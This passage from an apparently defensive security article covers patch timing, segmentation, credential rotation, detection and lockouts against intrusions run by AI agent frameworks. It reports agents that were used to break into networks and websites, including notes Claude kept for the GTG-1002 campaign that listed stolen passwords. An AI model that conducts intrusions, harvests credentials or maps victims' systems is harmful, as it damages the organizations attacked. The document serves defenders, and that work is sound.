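|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 97% missing, 14.0 days exposed | 87% missing, 11.3 days exposed |
| Every 14 days | 93% missing, 6.0 days exposed | 71% missing, 3.6 days exposed |
| Every 7 days | 86% missing, 2.6 days exposed | 43% missing, 0.6 days exposed |
| Every day | None missing | None missing |

Switching from monthly to weekly updates removes nearly all of the exposure to an attacker who needs four days. If the attacker needs one day instead of four, exposure quadruples on a weekly schedule but rises by only about a quarter on a monthly one. Faster attackers therefore take away much of the benefit that careful organizations used to get from weekly updates.

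Installing patches daily also carries risk, because a faulty patch can stop a hospital's booking system or a factory's production line. Many organizations therefore test patches first. They can install patches fastest on systems that anyone on the internet can reach and for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and test the rest for longer. If a vendor no longer supports a product, there may be no patch, and the organization has to replace the product or take it off the internet.

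Patching quickly would prevent many break-ins, but not all. In a sample of intrusions into customers' systems from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, attackers got in through flaws in third-party software in 44.5% of cases in the second half of 2025, and most of those flaws were already known. Weak or missing passwords accounted for 27.2%. Six months earlier, the shares had been 2.9% and 47.1%, so an organization that prepared only for the most common way in would have been unprepared for the one that replaced it.

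### When the patch comes too late

Defenders also need measures that work against a flaw nobody has patched yet. In October 2026, Google and Mandiant published remediation guidance for attacks that use agent frameworks (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *ARTEX and Friends*, 2026). Several older measures remain useful because defenders can apply them without knowing which flaw the attacker will use.

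**Segmentation** divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. If the print server cannot connect to the payroll database, an attacker who controls the print server has to find another way to reach the database. In the PaperCut case, the attackers gained full control within minutes, which leaves no time to add such barriers during an attack. Segmentation also limits what an agent can record, because the agent cannot map systems it cannot reach.

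**Changing credentials** makes part of an attacker's memory obsolete. The notes Claude kept for GTG-1002 listed stolen passwords, which an attacker could still use long after the victim had installed a patch. An exposed organization should therefore replace its passwords and access keys and end sessions that are already logged in. It also has to remove any hidden access the attacker still has, because the attacker may use it to collect the new credentials.

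Credentials can also be the original weakness. In one of the three Japanese cases, which no software patch would have prevented, the attacker entered a server that still used its default password and stole land records and email.

Detection works best while the agents' activity is easy to notice. A sudden burst of failed requests or a new connection between two machines can reveal an attack even when the flaw it uses is unknown. But Talos warns that these frameworks can act faster than people can recognize an attack and respond. If an agent takes over a network in ten minutes and an analyst doesn't read the alert for an hour, it is too late to contain the attack.

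Automatic containment, such as cutting a suspicious machine off from the network, removes that delay, but a false alarm can then disconnect a machine that people need. An organization can reduce the damage by deciding in advance which machines it can safely isolate without asking anyone, and by practising how to restore the others.

**Account lockouts** limit how much an attacker gains from retrying. If five wrong passwords lock an account for 30 minutes, even the fastest agent gets only 240 guesses a day at that account. Lockouts don't stop an attacker who has a stolen password or can exploit a flaw that bypasses the login page. Strict lockouts can also shut out the account's owner, and an attacker may trigger them deliberately.

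In November 2026, Google's analysts concluded that intrusions with these frameworks still use familiar methods, such as stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched systems. Markovic reports that they see the attacks' speed and scale as the new problem for defenders. If they are right, good security practice should still stop many of these attacks.

Trend Micro's findings in Japan support this. The attackers there still entered through outdated systems and configuration mistakes, and Trend Micro's researchers compared the attackers' work to "looking for unlocked doors". However, good practice includes finding every such system and keeping it up to date, which many organizations failed to do even when attackers were slower. Organizations also can't install a patch for a zero-day before the vendor has written one.

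In the September campaign against 1,200 websites, the agents failed at about 1,100, which gives a rough idea of how ordinary defenses perform. Some of those sites had probably installed their patches, while others may have run software that the agents did not know how to attack.
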